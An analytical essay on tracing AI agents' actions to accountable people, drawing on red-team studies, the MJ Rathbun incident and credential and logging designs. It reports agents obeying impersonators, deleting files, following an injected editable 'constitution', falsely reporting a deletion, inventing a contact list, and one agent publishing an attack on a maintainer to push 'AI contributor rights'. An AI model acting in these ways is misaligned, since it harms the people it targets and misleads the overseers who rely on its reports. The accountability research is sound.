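In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people other than an agent's owner can talk to it. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to messaging, files and long-term memory. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and email account and could run commands. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents over email and the chat service Discord and tried to make them misbehave.

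The agents often obeyed people with no authority over them. One agent gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner, and most of the emails had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a social security number from an email, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole message. The agents also resisted some attacks, for example by refusing to forge an email's sender.

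In the failure most relevant to tracing, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account number was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the researcher as its owner and deleted its memory and settings files. Anyone tracing the deletion through a log that recorded only display names would have attributed it to the owner.

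In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to store a link to a "constitution" that the researcher could edit later. New clauses led the agent to remove people from the chat server. The agent also shared the link with another agent without being asked. An investigator who opened the link a month later would see only the latest version, so a useful log has to keep a copy of what the agent read at the time.

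Shapira and colleagues found it hard to say who was responsible, even though they knew everyone involved and had the full conversations. In their main example, a researcher asked an agent to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email set-up, and did so after she approved twice. The reset cut off the agent's access to its email, and the owner had to reinstall the software. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server.

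Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the researcher, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent so much power, or the company that trained the model, and they leave the question open. This is a small version of the problem of many hands, which identifying people does not solve. Even with the question of fault unsettled, the owner can explain why a stranger was able to order a reset, and the researcher can explain why she asked for one.

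The study was designed to find weaknesses, so it cannot show how common they are. The software was also immature, and people prompted most of what the agents did. Newer models may be harder to fool. Even so, the false report of a deletion is a good reason to base an inquiry on the email system's records rather than an agent's description of its own work.

False reports can also spread between agents. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment called the AI Village, in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another company's agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it. A record of who created the file and what they based it on would have exposed the mistake.

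### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a Matplotlib maintainer, closed the agent's request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In another post, *Two Hours of War*, the agent planned to document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights" (crabby-rathbun, 2026).

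Shambaugh tried to find out who was behind the agent that attacked him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he used public records to show that the agent's account had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting by itself, but it does not show what instructions the agent had. The agent's own statements were no help, because it claimed both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself.

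Nobody had yet claimed the agent. Shambaugh invited its owner to write to him anonymously with a unique key and to post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Matching keys could prove only that the writer controlled the account.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes in a later post on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a "social experiment" and described giving the agent very little supervision, with replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the statement reads as an admission that the operator told the agent what to say, but it is probably missing a "not". The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

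These first-hand posts show that someone who could publish on the agent's blog claimed to run it, but they do not identify that person. Shambaugh found clues to the person's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. The AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* page also lists the operator as unidentified. The operator made tracing harder by switching between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

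Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, and outsiders cannot check them without the operator's private logs.

He argues that the degree of autonomy matters little to the public, since an agent that can be told to harass people is as worrying as one that does so unprompted. But it matters a good deal for blame, because ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise an agent. The agent's instructions included "Don't stand down" and described it as a programming god, but the agent could edit them, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. A dated record of each edit would show how much of the agent's character the operator had chosen.

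The operator gave an explanation, but this was not accountability in Bovens's sense, because Shambaugh could not compel answers to further questions and the operator faced no consequences as a named person. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive.

### From the order back to the official

To avoid this kind of dead end, an organisation has to create the necessary records before its agent acts. For the logistics agent, a complete system would work as follows:

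1. **Identifier.** Defence gives each running copy of the agent its own number, so that nobody can confuse two copies of the same software.
2. **Signed delegation.** Defence issues a digital document stating that this agent acts for Defence and which official answers for it. Defence signs it with a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature, and any later change to the document makes it invalid.
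3. **Limits and expiry.** The document also sets out what the agent may buy, how much it may spend and when its permission ends.
4. **Check by the counterparty.** Before accepting an order, the supplier's system verifies the signature, compares the order with the limits and asks Defence's server whether the permission is still valid.
5. **Protected log.** Each side signs its own records. Every entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Both sides keep copies of the latest code, which prevents either from quietly rewriting the whole log.
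6. **Reconstruction.** An investigator starts with the delivery and works back to the order, the agent, the delegation and finally the official.

Reid and colleagues point out that a signed record proves that the signer vouched for a version of events, not that those events happened. The signature makes it difficult for the signer to give a different version later.

### Three designs compared

Authenticated delegation covers the first four steps. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed a version that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with" buttons on websites. Three linked credentials identify the user, identify the agent and record what the user has allowed the agent to do. This is a design, not an experiment, but many organisations already use the standards it builds on. Its main limitation is that a permission does not show what the agent later did with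 it.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Binding Agent ID* that a secret key proves only that someone has the key. Their system also checks the operator's biometric data, such as a face or fingerprint, and registers the link between user and agent on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. The agent then produces a mathematical proof that it is running the registered program, and others can verify this proof without seeing the code.

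Lin and colleagues built a prototype in which verifying a proof takes milliseconds, which is fast enough for ordinary trade, but producing such a proof usually takes far longer. The biometric check also suits a personal shopping assistant better than an agent that buys parts while its officer sleeps. A proof that the right program ran does not show that the program worked well, so an agent that confuses similar part numbers would still pass.

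*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) concentrates on the last two steps. In its system, every message between agents carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it was based on, and its intended effect. After an accident, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. For each remaining command, it reruns events without that command to see whether the accident would still have happened.

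Each cause has a grade of 1/(*c* + *w*), where *c* is the number of messages that together make up the cause and *w* is the number of other facts the calculation must hold fixed. If cancelling one order would have prevented the loss by itself, that order has a grade of 1. If two managers each approved the order and either approval would have been enough, the cause consists of both approvals, and each manager's grade is 1/2. The grades do not have to add up to 1, so Audita avoids the doubtful completeness condition behind the Accountability Horizon.

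A high grade does not by itself imply fault. Du and Chen describe an insider who programs an agent to do harm only when an innocent party's message arrives. The message is then a cause, since the harm would not have happened without it. Audita therefore reports separately whether each party had a duty, whether it broke that duty, and whether the breach made a difference.

Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems. It made about a third as many errors in assigning responsibility as the standard method, in which a language model processes the log and identifies the agent at fault. On an earlier benchmark, the best versions of that standard method identified the right agent only 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. On a second test, based on reports of robot accidents, Audita assigned responsibility exactly as it should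 have and assigned no blame for genuine accidents. Du and Chen designed that test and planted the correct answers, so a messy commercial dispute would be harder.

Audita's guarantees also assume that investigators can rerun the agents exactly, that all influence passes through the recorded messages and that nobody steals a key. Investigators probably couldn't rerun the logistics agent exactly if its language model ran on an AI company's servers, and Audita could then offer only statistical evidence. Audita grades the holder of each key, which is sometimes software, so it would need something like authenticated delegation to trace the key to a person.

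The three designs therefore complement each other more than they compete. Defence could start with authenticated delegation and signed logs, which are enough to answer most questions about a purchase. Proofs of the running code and replays of events make more sense for machines that can injure people.

Common standards are still at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and Shapira and colleagues report that its priorities include identity, authorisation and security. In August, Reid and colleagues wrote that the technical building blocks were mature, but that no widely trusted body issued credentials for agents and no standards body had taken on organising such a body. Closed networks are further ahead. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and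 banks recognise that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf.

### A limit of A$50,000 and an order for A$180,000

Suppose the logistics officer limits her agent to A$50,000 per order. Brake valves cost A$150 each, so it can buy up to 333 at a time. One night it orders 1,200 for A$180,000, the supplier's sales agent accepts, and the valves leave the warehouse before anyone at Defence is awake.

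What each party can prove depends on the records:

| Party | Without the records | With the records |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Someone used a Defence account to order the valves | Which agent placed the order, for whom, and under what permission |
| Defence | Its settings show a limit of A$50,000 today | The limit was A$50,000 that night, and the supplier received it |
| Logistics officer | Nothing beyond her own word that she set the limit | When she set it, and that nobody changed it before the order |
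| Contractor that built the agent | Its software is supposed to obey limits | Whether the software received the limit, and what it did next |
| Ambulance service | Its own valve arrived late | Nothing more, unless someone who has the records shares them |

If the supplier's system had made the check in step 4, it would have refused the order. If the system received the delegation and ignored it, the supplier can hardly argue that it believed the agent had permission, which would weaken its claim to be paid. The officer can show that she set a sensible limit, and the contractor then has to explain why its software exceeded that limit.

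The records might instead point to Defence. Suppose the officer set the limit at A$200,000 and reduced it to A$50,000 at 4 p.m. on Friday, but the agent still holds the old delegation when it places the order at 2 a.m. on Saturday. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a buyer halves an agent's $20,000 limit during a negotiation but the agent checked its authority only at the start. If Defence's server still listed the old permission as valid, the supplier did nothing wrong, and the person to question is whoever designed a system in which the change had still not taken effect ten hours later.

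An agent could also spend A$180,000 without breaking the limit on single orders. If it placed four A$45,000 orders, each for 300 valves, every order would pass the supplier's check. A monthly cap would help, but if the agent used four suppliers, each would see only one order, and only Defence could add them up. The log would make it easy to find out what had happened, and the officer would have to explain why she limited single orders but not the total.

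In all three versions, a delay before large purchases become final might do more good than a perfect log. Reid and colleagues recommend such clearance periods. If every order above A$25,000 had not become final until noon the next working day, the officer could have cancelled any of these orders before the valves left the warehouse.

### When the records fail or mislead

A thief who copies the agent's secret key can place an order that passes every check. Binding Agent ID makes this harder, because the thief would also need to get past the biometric check and run the registered program. A short expiry limits the damage from any stolen credential that the thief cannot renew. A one-day credential stolen after an hour remains useful for another 23 hours, while a one-hour credential would already have expired. But short-lived credentials need frequent renewal. An agent that runs for 90 days would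 need 2,160 hourly credentials, and an outage at the issuing server would stop its work. After a theft, it is fair to ask the officer how she protected the key and how soon she noticed, but not to treat the thief's purchases as hers.

Privacy is a reason not to put a person's name in every delegation. The officer's name would end up in every supplier's database, and a foreign intelligence service would value a list of who runs which military system. Defence could use an office number instead and keep its own record of the officer's name. This works only if someone has a duty to reveal the name when a proper forum asks for it. A similar arrangement could have protected MJ Rathbun's operator from an online mob while still letting a court identify the operator.

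The easiest way to avoid being traced is not to register the agent. Anyone can run an open-source agent on their own computer, and no authority can make them obtain a credential for it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them. If one person can create dozens of agents, the fact that many agents vouch for one another is poor evidence that any of them is trustworthy.

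A supplier can protect itself by refusing to deal with unregistered agents, because an agent can't buy valves without the supplier's agreement. Refusal didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent he turned away could attack him without his cooperation. Only the companies that hosted its accounts and blog could have demanded an identity first. Shambaugh therefore wants obligations on platforms as well as rules that make agents traceable to their owners.

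Subcontracting can create further gaps, as when Defence's agent hires a haulier's agent, which hires a customs broker's agent. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on less authority than it has, and that the receiving agent check this authority again before every important step. For example, Defence's agent might have A$50,000 to spend on parts, the haulier's agent A$5,000 for transport and the broker's agent A$500 for fees, and the party above would sign each delegation.

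A single careless firm can break the chain of records that links an agent's act to a person. If four firms each keep usable records 95% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all four will have usable records only about 81% of the time. The firm just before the break still knows whom it hired. It would be reasonable to make that firm answer for the gap, since it could have insisted on records or hired someone else. This would also give every firm in the chain a reason to check the firm it hires.

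Even a complete set of records can lead to the wrong person. Suppose the contractor's set-up form had a box for an accountable person, and somebody typed in the logistics officer's name. She cannot change the agent's limits, read its log or withdraw its permission. After the order for A$180,000, an investigator would find her within minutes and might not look for whoever chose the limits. Good tracing would then have made her a moral crumple zone more quickly than a missing log could. Her digital signature would not settle the matter, because it proves only that someone used her key. She may not have understood what she was signing or been free to refuse.

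The delegation should therefore also record who set each limit and who can stop the agent. Before the agent goes live, Defence could test whether the officer can stop it by asking her to withdraw its permission and then having the supplier's system check a trial order. If the order still goes through, she does not yet have enough control over the agent to be fairly named as accountable for it.
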